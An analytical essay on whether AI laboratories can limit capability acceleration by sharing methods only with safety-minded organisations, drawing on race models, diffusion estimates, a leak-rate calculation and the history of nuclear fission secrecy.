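# How methods leak from safety-minded AI laboratories, and whether restricted sharing still limits acceleration

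## The case for sharing methods only among safety-minded laboratories

AI developers improve their systems partly by buying more computing power and partly by finding better methods. For most of the field's history, researchers published those methods freely. Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe now doubt that this is wise. A published method helps every developer, including those who give little thought to the danger, so it may bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe. One response is restricted sharing, in which a laboratory shares its methods only with chosen organisations.

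Hobbhahn and Räuker, in *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the reasoning in a few lines. Suppose that an aligned organisation, meaning a developer or research group whose concern about AI risk guides its work, advances the state of the art. It has good intentions, and it shares its methods only with other aligned organisations. If all goes well, unaligned actors get nothing from the advance and move no faster than before. (An unaligned actor is a developer, chip maker or researcher whose work that concern does not guide. The word does not imply malice.)

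According to the post, the plan could fail in two ways. The information may leak to others against its holder's wishes, or the details may stay secret while the result alone speeds others up. For example, if an aligned organisation made a better chip, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, might accelerate its own work because it would now know that such a chip was feasible. This speed-up from learning that something can be done, without learning how, is called a demonstration effect. The post does not mention a further problem with the Nvidia case. Nvidia sells to almost everyone, so a faster Nvidia means cheaper or more plentiful computing for every developer, a process known as hardware feedback.

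Hobbhahn and Räuker did not estimate how likely either failure is, and they wrote before most of the relevant evidence existed. Their post dates from early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. They counted the AI safety papers of 2021 for it, and a commenter on the revised version, *How harmful are improvements in AI?*, called the paper on the language model GPT-NeoX-20B recent. EleutherAI, which built the model, had scheduled that paper for 9 February 2022.

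### What can escape

A capability-relevant method is any algorithm, training recipe, data technique or engineering practice that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. It can be as ordinary as knowing how to set up a cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train large models) efficiently, which is one of Hobbhahn and Räuker's examples. A laboratory's engineers might, for instance, find a way to divide a training run among ten thousand chips so that the chips spend less time waiting for one another, cutting the cost of the run by a third. The method might fit into a few pages of notes, and any competitor with similar chips could use it.

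Four things can leak from that laboratory. The easiest to pass on is the fact that the method works. A rival who hears that somebody has trained a large model for two-thirds of the usual price knows that the method is worth searching for. The second is the method itself, which can leak through notes, code or an engineer who remembers it, and which saves the rival the search. The third is the trained model, a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without knowing how it was made. If the developer lets the public download the file, the model is called open-weight. The fourth is the model's outputs, the text or code it returns to users. A competitor can collect these in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

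GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, shows how differently a developer can treat the four. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* recounts that OpenAI published a paper detailing the model, which made the fact and a good part of the method public at once. OpenAI withheld the training data and kept the model in-house, although it had released the two earlier GPT models. It sold the outputs through an API, an interface over which customers' programs send text and receive the model's reply. It also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence.

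Restricted sharing limits access to the method, and usually to the model too. It does much less to hide the fact that a result is possible, which rivals learn when a laboratory announces the result or merely sells a product they cannot match. It gives no control over outputs that customers have already paid for. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe two failures of restricted sharing, which cover leaked information and demonstrated results, but their argument does not address outputs. Even if a laboratory kept every method secret and suffered no theft, its competitors could still learn a good deal from its product's outputs.

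### Four views of acceleration

Acceleration here means that a given AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. Hobbhahn and Räuker arranged opinion about it into four views, to which their revised version gives short names:

- No acceleration: advanced AI might be terrible, so anything that brings it sooner is bad, at least until there are sufficient answers on safety.
- Accepting side effects: safety researchers have to work with state-of-the-art systems, and now and then they will solve a problem that other institutions have not yet met. Some minimal acceleration may follow.
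- Gaining control: aligned organisations should push the state of the art forward themselves, because whoever holds the important algorithms or architectures can decide who gets access to them.
- Accelerating everything: AI will probably be good, and the sooner it comes the better.

Restricted sharing is the working part of gaining control. The more probable accidental acceleration seems, the authors concluded, the more one should favour no acceleration over accepting side effects, and especially over gaining control. It is easy to see why the damage falls unevenly. A group that merely tolerates side effects loses a by-product when something leaks. A group that has pushed the frontier in order to hold it has created the advance it was worried about, and then lost the say over who uses it. (Someone who wants to accelerate everything has no reason to mind a leak.)

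The post also gives other reasons for control. If unaligned developers are reckless, or if a hostile or unstable actor may build the first transformative system, keeping the best methods away from them matters more. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the underlying dilemma that pushing AI forward too fast could lead to catastrophe, while going too slowly could let someone less cautious get there first. Hobbhahn and Räuker also imagined a high-pressure case in which access to an aligned organisation's technology is so valuable that other companies change their missions to obtain it.

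Both arguments depend on the method staying secret. Rivals' recklessness is a reason to keep a method from them, but if the method leaks, it is equally a reason to regret having developed it. And no company will change its mission for access to something that it can copy, steal or work out for itself within a few months. The likelihood of leaks therefore affects how much weight several of the other considerations deserve.

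Some objections to gaining control have nothing to do with leaks. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Räuker's revised post briefly objected that power corrupts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compared the plan of building a safe machine before someone else builds a ruinous one with the simpler option of trying to prevent ruinous machines from being built at all, which she thought deserved at least a hearing. Hobbhahn and Räuker did not choose among the first three views. They thought that no acceleration would be the default if everyone in AI worked on alignment, and that the other two views arise only because unaligned actors keep advancing the field.

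### MIRI's silence and EleutherAI's 99%

The post leans on two earlier positions, and they point in opposite directions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has mostly worked on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. In November 2018, its executive director announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default": most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite this as a response to the risk of acceleration. Soares also wanted to save the time it takes to write up results, and he reported that researchers thought more freely in private. To explain the worry about acceleration, he compared the institute's work to probability theory, which a programmer hardly needs to build an image classifier but which was central to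 how researchers discovered machine learning. Nobody can say in advance which insights will play such a role, so he argued for caution and possibly very long delays.

Soares also wanted to keep open the choice of which groups would see each finding, including other closed safety groups, which is a basic form of restricted sharing. He conceded that the longer a group waits, the more likely someone else is to find the result independently. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the institute's move useful in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), if only because it would generate data about the consequences. But the experiment is limited, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a silent institute has kept back, and Soares himself thought the institute's existing theories were of no practical use to working machine learning researchers. Findings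 that few competitors want are easier to keep secret than a method that cuts the cost of a training run by a third.

EleutherAI argued for open release. By its own account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group answered critics' safety objections in *Why release a large language model*. The essay's best-known claim is that more than 99% of the harm from releasing GPT-3 came from publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model is to build. The group argued that if performance keeps improving with scale, any well-funded actor can build one by spending more money, and it listed six other large models as evidence that several were already doing so. It also noted that OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. On this view, if volunteers with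 donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could, so withholding one more copy would protect nobody.

The 99% is a figure of speech. EleutherAI gave no calculation for it and was defending a release it had already decided to make. The claim also combines two of the things that can leak, the knowledge that something is feasible and the method for doing it. Hobbhahn and Räuker read it as a claim about the first, the demonstration effect. But the GPT-3 paper described the model as well as its results, so rivals learned on the same day that it could be done and much of how to do it. Even if the 99% were exactly right, a laboratory could not infer from it what happens when it announces a result but withholds the method, which is the case that matters for restricted sharing. EleutherAI also used "damage" loosely, to cover disinformation as well as the pace of development, and a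 paper could contribute a great deal to one and little to the other. The historical record is better evidence than the 99% of how quickly others matched GPT-3.

EleutherAI's case for openness covered only models of a kind that others already had. It wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. A member of the group commented on Hobbhahn and Räuker's revised post that EleutherAI's models were far behind the frontier and so added very little to capabilities, while safety researchers needed large models to study. The reply was that access that benefits aligned researchers can also benefit unaligned ones.

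### Who counts as aligned

Restricted sharing needs a list of trusted recipients, and there is no agreed way to decide who belongs on it. Hobbhahn and Räuker admitted that no clear threshold separates aligned actors from the rest. Even Nvidia, their example of a rather unaligned actor, does some safety research.

MIRI and EleutherAI show the difficulty better. Both professed to take the danger of AI very seriously, but MIRI stopped publishing, while EleutherAI set out to reproduce a model that its maker had withheld. Its members wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that they did this partly so that the dangers of such models "would not be hidden behind closed doors." A laboratory that shared its methods with every organisation sincerely concerned about AI risk might therefore share them with one that considers publication safer, and the methods could become public without anyone being careless or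 dishonest.

The line between safety work and capability work is also blurred. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) likened the field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Hobbhahn and Räuker supposed that most safety-conscious laboratories accept side effects and a few want no acceleration, while most unaligned laboratories fall somewhere between gaining control and accelerating everything. An aligned organisation that pursues control therefore behaves, as far as an outsider can see, much like the laboratories it means to restrain. It differs in its intentions, which are hard to verify and may change. "Aligned" is best taken as a description of an organisation's stated and apparent purpose, not as a guarantee of its conduct or of the safety of its models.

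### How much delay, and against whom?

If a laboratory has picked its partners well, secrecy gives it a head start, which is the time between its getting a method and its rivals getting the same method or an equivalent. Methods, code, data and models spread between developers by many routes, a process known as diffusion, and the head start lasts only as long as the fastest route takes. If a rival would need two years to rediscover a method unaided, one year once it knew that the method existed, and six months to hire somebody who had used it, the head start is six months. Closing the fastest route extends the head start only until a rival can get the method by the next fastest.

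The value of keeping a method secret also depends on the alternative. Compared with publishing the method, sharing it only among friends will almost certainly cause some delay. Compared with never developing it, the net effect may be harmful, because the result itself can prompt others to start work. The first comparison suits a laboratory that already has the method, while the second suits one deciding whether to push the frontier at all. The case for gaining control depends on the second. Hobbhahn and Räuker warned that this comparison invites self-deception, because it is easy to say that someone else would have found the technique anyway and hard or impossible to check. Their rough count gives that excuse some support. They found 533 safety papers for 2021 against at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning in general, so many other people are looking. But they had little confidence in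 the method, and they suspected that safety researchers may contribute disproportionately to acceleration because of their interest in the most advanced systems.

The delay from restricted sharing will also differ from one rival to the next, because a group of volunteers, a chip maker, a well-funded competitor and a state intelligence service have different ways of obtaining a method. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the harm. If anything like that is true, a policy that holds back a thousand hobbyists for two years and the strongest competitor for two weeks has achieved very little. An assessment of restricted sharing therefore needs to estimate the delay for each kind of rival separately.

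## What models of disclosure and competition predict

Theorists began studying disclosure well before the leading AI laboratories had many methods to keep secret. Some studied what a rival can learn from a partly kept secret, and others studied how competitors behave once they know who is ahead. Their models contain no measurements of AI laboratories, so they cannot be used to estimate how many months of lead a particular secret provides. They are more useful for identifying which quantities matter and when a plausible conclusion would be reversed.

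### What a rival learns without the details

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. He distinguished these hazards by what is passed on. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard because its details are dangerous. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, a well-prepared developer who hears that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom added that it sometimes helps merely to know that somebody has built one, which is the demonstration effect that worried Hobbhahn and Räuker.

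An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Somebody looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of options to search through, and anything that singles out a promising one shortens the search. The same applies to AI methods. Suppose researchers have published five techniques that might make training cheaper, and only one laboratory knows which of them works on a large model. If an engineer from that laboratory mentions the right one at a conference, that may save a competitor four expensive experiments, even though the technique was already public.

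Secrecy can draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding it may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. A laboratory that publishes on everything except one topic runs a similar risk. MIRI's general silence largely avoids this risk, because outsiders can infer little from it about any single finding.

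The typology lists hazards without assessing how common or serious each one is, so a laboratory cannot use it to judge whether announcing a result would do it more harm than losing the code.

### Openness in the short run and the long run

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines what happens when developers release their source code promptly and publish freely about their algorithms and ideas. Bostrom thought that in the short run this would let more people use existing techniques at little extra cost, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. That assumption was reasonable when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but it is weaker for laboratories that withhold more, because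 each disclosure then adds more to what rivals know.

Over a somewhat longer period, a firm that cannot profit from exclusive use of its ideas may spend less on finding them, so a rule that forced every developer to be open might speed progress or slow it. A single laboratory that chooses to be open has little effect on other firms' incentives, and he judged that it would probably speed up the field. If so, a single laboratory that stops sharing its work probably slows the field a little. That laboratory may also have trouble recruiting, because good researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

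In considering the long run, he gave little weight to speed itself. He worried more that openness would bring competitors closer together in the last stages before extremely advanced AI. If making such a system safe takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished, a leader with rivals close behind cannot stop for that long without handing the lead to someone less careful. It also cannot accept a safety mechanism that makes its system a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

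On this argument, restricted sharing helps only if the lead is long enough for the safety work and the leading laboratory is willing to use the time for it. A laboratory that keeps a method secret but uses the extra months to build something even more capable has gained nothing for safety. If the safety work takes six months, a four-month lead may not be enough.

The paper also gives arguments for openness. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. It also lets outsiders correct a project's optimism about its own safety, which is easier to misjudge than performance because it is harder to test. Bostrom allowed that an exceptionally altruistic group might be right to keep less conscientious outsiders away, but he noted that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic whether they are or not. That warning applies to anyone who draws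 up a list of aligned organisations.

He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good so long as it reveals little else, but that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. He suggested that a project might publish its code and algorithms early and keep them closed late, because anything published long before the final stage will have spread by then anyway. But he warned that a promise of openness will not reassure anyone that a laboratory means to share the benefits if the laboratory can revoke it, and that closing an open project may be harder than opening a closed one. The plan also requires a laboratory to recognise the final stage when it arrives.

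In a note, he sketched how secrecy favours large groups. If building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and a closed group must find all of them itself, its chance of success is its chance of finding any one idea, raised to the power k. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in the time available. Ten researchers who pool their work then have a 65% chance for each. If three ideas are needed, the lone researcher succeeds 0.1% of the time and the group about 28%, so ten times the people succeed some 280 times as often. If everyone published instead, and the winner only had to add the last idea to a common stock, the group's advantage would be roughly tenfold. He called the model too simple to be realistic, but it does give restricted sharing a second justification, because several small laboratories that share their methods only with each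 other gain the advantage of a large closed group. Any large unaligned competitor that keeps its own work closed gains the same advantage.

### When competitors know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about close races using n competing teams. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking, since a team can gain a lot by lowering its safety when μ is low.

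The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful.
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead Δ over the runner-up, and s = Δ/e.

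(In each case, s stops at 1.) Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Whether teams take more risks when they know one another's positions or only their own depends on the conditions. Teams that know only their own position take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When positions are public, a close second is enough to make the winner reckless. If skill matters a great deal, close seconds are more common than fields where every team is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. When enmity and μ are both low, it is more dangerous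 for teams to know only their own positions, as the right-hand column shows.

"Information" in this model means knowledge of who is ahead, not of the methods that put them there. A laboratory that hides its training recipe but publishes its benchmark scores has still made its position public, and at high enmity that can be the most dangerous of the three cases. A leaked method can also raise the risk of disaster, even if no capability arrives sooner, because it narrows the leader's advantage. With enmity at 1, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.25 halves its safety level, and the chance of disaster if it wins rises from 50% to 75%.

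The model assumes that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck in. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology, in which a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a lead in performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

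In the main simulation, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part, so a close rival has little to gain by cutting corners, and states that can see each other's capabilities both become much more careful. States that know only their own capabilities adjust more slowly, so weak ones keep taking risks. The authors expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, which implies that competitors should know each other's capabilities early on but not later.

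This resembles Bostrom's advice to be open early and closed late, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he co-authored the older race model, which the newer one generalises. His advice is also about sharing algorithms and code, while the newer model's is about disclosing positions in the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with historical races. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Each superpower already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American project. The first American satellite followed within four months. The Americans learned mainly that they were behind. This suggests that a demonstration can speed rivals up by giving them a reason to spend, even if they never doubted that the technology was possible.

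The paper's example of dangerous ignorance is the missile race of the same years. Soviet leaders boasted of a missile force they did not have, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had learned that it led by 40 missiles to 4. It still went on to build more than a thousand by 1965, which the earlier mistake does not easily explain. The paper gives only one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the history can illustrate how the proposed mechanisms might work but cannot confirm them.

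One extension of the basic model fits AI better. If the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests, each side benefits less from its own caution, and risk rises whatever the two sides know. A leak that gives a second developer a dangerous capability could have this effect even if the leader stays ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar conclusion for moderately hostile competitors or a weak laggard, finding that the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

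In a related model by Stafford and colleagues, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a wider gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

None of these race models includes leaks. Emery-Xu and colleagues fixed in advance what each side knows and left voluntary disclosure and spying for later work. They also fixed the number of competitors, although an announcement may attract new ones.

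### Cheaper training for everyone

The number of competitors depends partly on what training costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a curve that relates a developer's spending on computing to the performance of the resulting model. Better chips raise the curve by providing more operations per dollar, and better algorithms raise it by getting more performance from each operation. When the curve rises, a given performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, and a given budget buys higher performance. The paper calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect.

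The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But the developer with the largest budget benefits from the same improvements, so by the time an individual can afford a capability that once needed a giant company, the company has usually developed a better one.

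In the race models' terms, the access effect adds competitors and the performance effect helps the leader stay ahead. The lead shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left a leader little room to improve while others caught up. A lead also doesn't always protect people. If a capability is dangerous in itself, the tenth developer to reach it is a threat even though the first has something better. The leader may be able to use its better models for defence, but the authors doubt that this would work in every field, and they give biotechnology as one example of where it might not.

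In their basic model, every developer gets each improvement immediately. They then relaxed this assumption because frontier developers had stopped publishing many of their algorithmic advances, which now spread only through leaks or parallel invention. A secret method raises only its owner's curve unless it leaks, in which case it raises every developer's.

If a rival obtains the method that cuts the cost of a training run by a third, it can do with $100 million what used to take $150 million. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If other models improved at that pace, a saving of a third would equal a little over five months of ordinary progress. Rivals without the method would reach the owner's original costs in about that time, but the same progress would have lowered the owner's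 costs too, so the owner would still be ahead.

### A head start in numbers

A small calculation shows how leaks and rediscovery combine. All its inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that n people know a method and that each of them has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any month, by whatever route. The combined leak rate is then h = 0.005n a month, and the chance that the secret has survived for t months is e^(−ht), where e is again the base of natural logarithms. Suppose also that rivals will find the method themselves after R months if nobody leaks it. The head start ends with the leak or the rediscovery, whichever comes first. Adding up the chance of survival over every moment from 0 to R gives the average:

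expected head start = (1 − e^(−hR)) / h

If rivals need six months to rediscover the method unaided, but only three once they have seen that it works, the formula gives:

| People who know | Result kept quiet (R = 6) | Result demonstrated (R = 3) | Lost through the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 months | 2.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | 1.0 month |

A method leaks sooner when more people know it. If a laboratory where ten people know the method shares it with four partners of the same size, it loses about two months of its lead. Restricted sharing shortens the lead even when every partner is trustworthy by ordinary standards.

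Demonstrating the result shortens the head start most when the secret is well kept. A shorter R removes months from the end of the head start, and those months matter only if the secret would have lasted that long. Ten people have a 74% chance of keeping it for six months, and fifty have a 22% chance. With 200 people, the average head start is about a month with or without the demonstration. A laboratory that guards a method closely should therefore be especially reluctant to demonstrate the result. Once it has done so, however, bringing in the four partners shortens the head start by only 0.7 months instead of two.

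### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but in practice a single intruder may copy everything from a shared server, and all fifty people may work under the same good or bad security. Suppose the circle of fifty is equally likely not to leak at all or to leak at twice the assumed rate. The average leak rate is unchanged, but the average head start rises from 3.1 months to just under four: the full six months if the circle doesn't leak, and about 1.9 on average if it does. Headcount is also a poor guide to the risk of adding a partner, since a careless organisation of five people may be riskier than a careful one of forty.

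The leak rate may not stay constant either. Bostrom suggested, in discussing military research, that information may leak faster as the technological gap widens, and that a country might be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Developing new generations faster would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead. For an AI laboratory that intends to advance the frontier in order to control it, this possibility is more serious than any change in the inputs above.

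Leaks are rarely complete. A rival may get a hint that only shortens its search, and even full notes take time to understand and use. If a leaked method takes two months to implement, the head start in the first column of the table rises to 5.6 months with ten people and 4.5 with fifty. The head start lost by sharing with fifty people instead of ten falls by almost half, to about 1.1 months. Methods that are hard to copy from a description are therefore safer to share, at least until a rival hires somebody who has already made them work.

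A leading model also depends on more than one secret. If a rival needs three separate methods, each known to a different fifty people, and cannot match the leader until it has them all, the average head start is 4.9 months instead of 3.1. The 4.9-month figure is too high if the same engineers know all three methods. A laboratory that keeps making discoveries may stay ahead even though each one leaks, as Bostrom imagined the leader in military technology doing. The leaks would still help its rivals move faster than they otherwise would have.

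Finally, R differs between rivals. The time competitors took to match GPT-3 or o1 gives a rough estimate of R for well-funded laboratories, and the lag between leading models and their followers gives a rougher one. Suppose that a group of volunteers would need two years to rediscover the method, a strong competitor would need three months, and a leak reaches both. Sharing the method with fifty people instead of ten cuts the expected head start over the volunteers from fourteen months to four, but over the strong competitor only from 2.8 months to 2.1, because that competitor would soon have rediscovered the method anyway.

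## What secrecy did in nuclear physics and cryptography

Nobody can tell how long a secret lasted until the archives open, and those on nuclear physics and cryptography are now largely open. In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, and in the 1970s a British intelligence agency kept a new kind of cipher secret.

### Szilard's cooperating laboratories

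The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed something close to restricted sharing in 1935. He feared that a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle strikes an atom and releases two more particles that strike other atoms, could be used to make a bomb. He suggested that scientists show dangerous results only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his proposed reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

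Then, around the start of 1939, physicists in Europe discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard, now in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

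The Columbia physicists had reached the same result independently and had asked their journal to hold the papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. The manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

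Joliot-Curie refused to join the plan. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he feared that somebody else would publish first, leaving him struggling to pay for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were behind the plan, so he doubted that everyone would keep to it. He also thought that copies passing privately around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken news release, which credited Americans with his result, made it look as if the secret was already out. His refusal ended the plan, and Columbia published as well.

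On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German scientists to write to two ministries. Official research followed in both countries. According to Weart, the Paris and Columbia groups both imagined that laboratories everywhere were racing them to the answer, but they were the only two that had been doing this kind of experiment. The argument that someone else would publish the result anyway was therefore wrong in this case, at least for the moment.

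### The results that stayed secret

Secrecy worked better a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he complied when a senior colleague asked. German scientists measured carbon later that year, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

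Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because the German project was also fragmented and its leaders asked for little money. The silence hurt the Allies as well, since British scientists also went on thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

Other secrets got out because the people who held them did not recognise them as secrets. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few weeks later two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process in the *Physical Review* because they had not connected it with fission.

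The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a voluntary review. Editors sent him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee passed the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government involvement. It helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, that France was collapsing, and that Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit.

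### What the silence gave away

TIME reported the censorship and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on fission before the war, noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned the subject. He inferred that scientists in those countries were doing secret work, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge action, as Pais (1990) describes in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. A specialist who knew what the journals should have contained could learn a good deal from what was missing. This is the best-known example of the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

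The letter's influence is much less certain. The Nuclear Museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and a participant in the Soviet project told an interviewer only that it may have played some role. Stalin did order a small project in September 1942, but Moscow also had spies, so he would probably have had enough reason to do so without the letter.

### Spies, a book and Hiroshima

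A leak ends a head start only if the recipient believes it and has the resources to use it. In the summer of 1941, a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. By October a Soviet agent had sent the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, gives two reasons: the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick.

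Later leaks were more useful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Pressed for time, the Soviet designers copied it and tested their first bomb in August 1949. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, puts the likely date without espionage at 1951 or 1952, two or three years later.

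Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is wary of any such figure. The Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. The spies also helped most with the design, but most of the work in making a bomb is producing the fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium.

Hiroshima probably did more to speed up the Soviet project than the stolen design did. In May 1945, when the project had perhaps a thousand people or fewer, its leaders were asking for 400 more for the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. He had known for years that the Americans were trying to build one, but in August 1945 he learned how destructive it was and how much it would matter in dealing with the United States. The demonstration gave a rival a reason to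 spend, as Sputnik later did for the Americans. Nobody knows when the Soviet bomb would have arrived without Hiroshima, so there is no estimate of the time it saved to compare with the two or three years saved by espionage.

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), usually known as the Smyth Report, outlined which methods of producing fissile material had worked. It also described Szilard's failed attempt to stop the publication of fission research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought that rivals would learn the broad picture from newspapers anyway, and he concentrated on protecting the details. Critics replied that the broad picture was the valuable part, because anyone who knew which methods worked would discover the details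 while pursuing them.

Soviet editors soon published a translation. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined it in 1948, he found a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from operating. The Americans had cut that sentence from their second edition, but the translators, who worked mainly from that edition, noticed the cut and restored the sentence. It is unclear how much time the report saved the Soviet project, since its leaders already had better information from Fuchs. The report may have been more useful to the many Soviet scientists who never saw the stolen papers.

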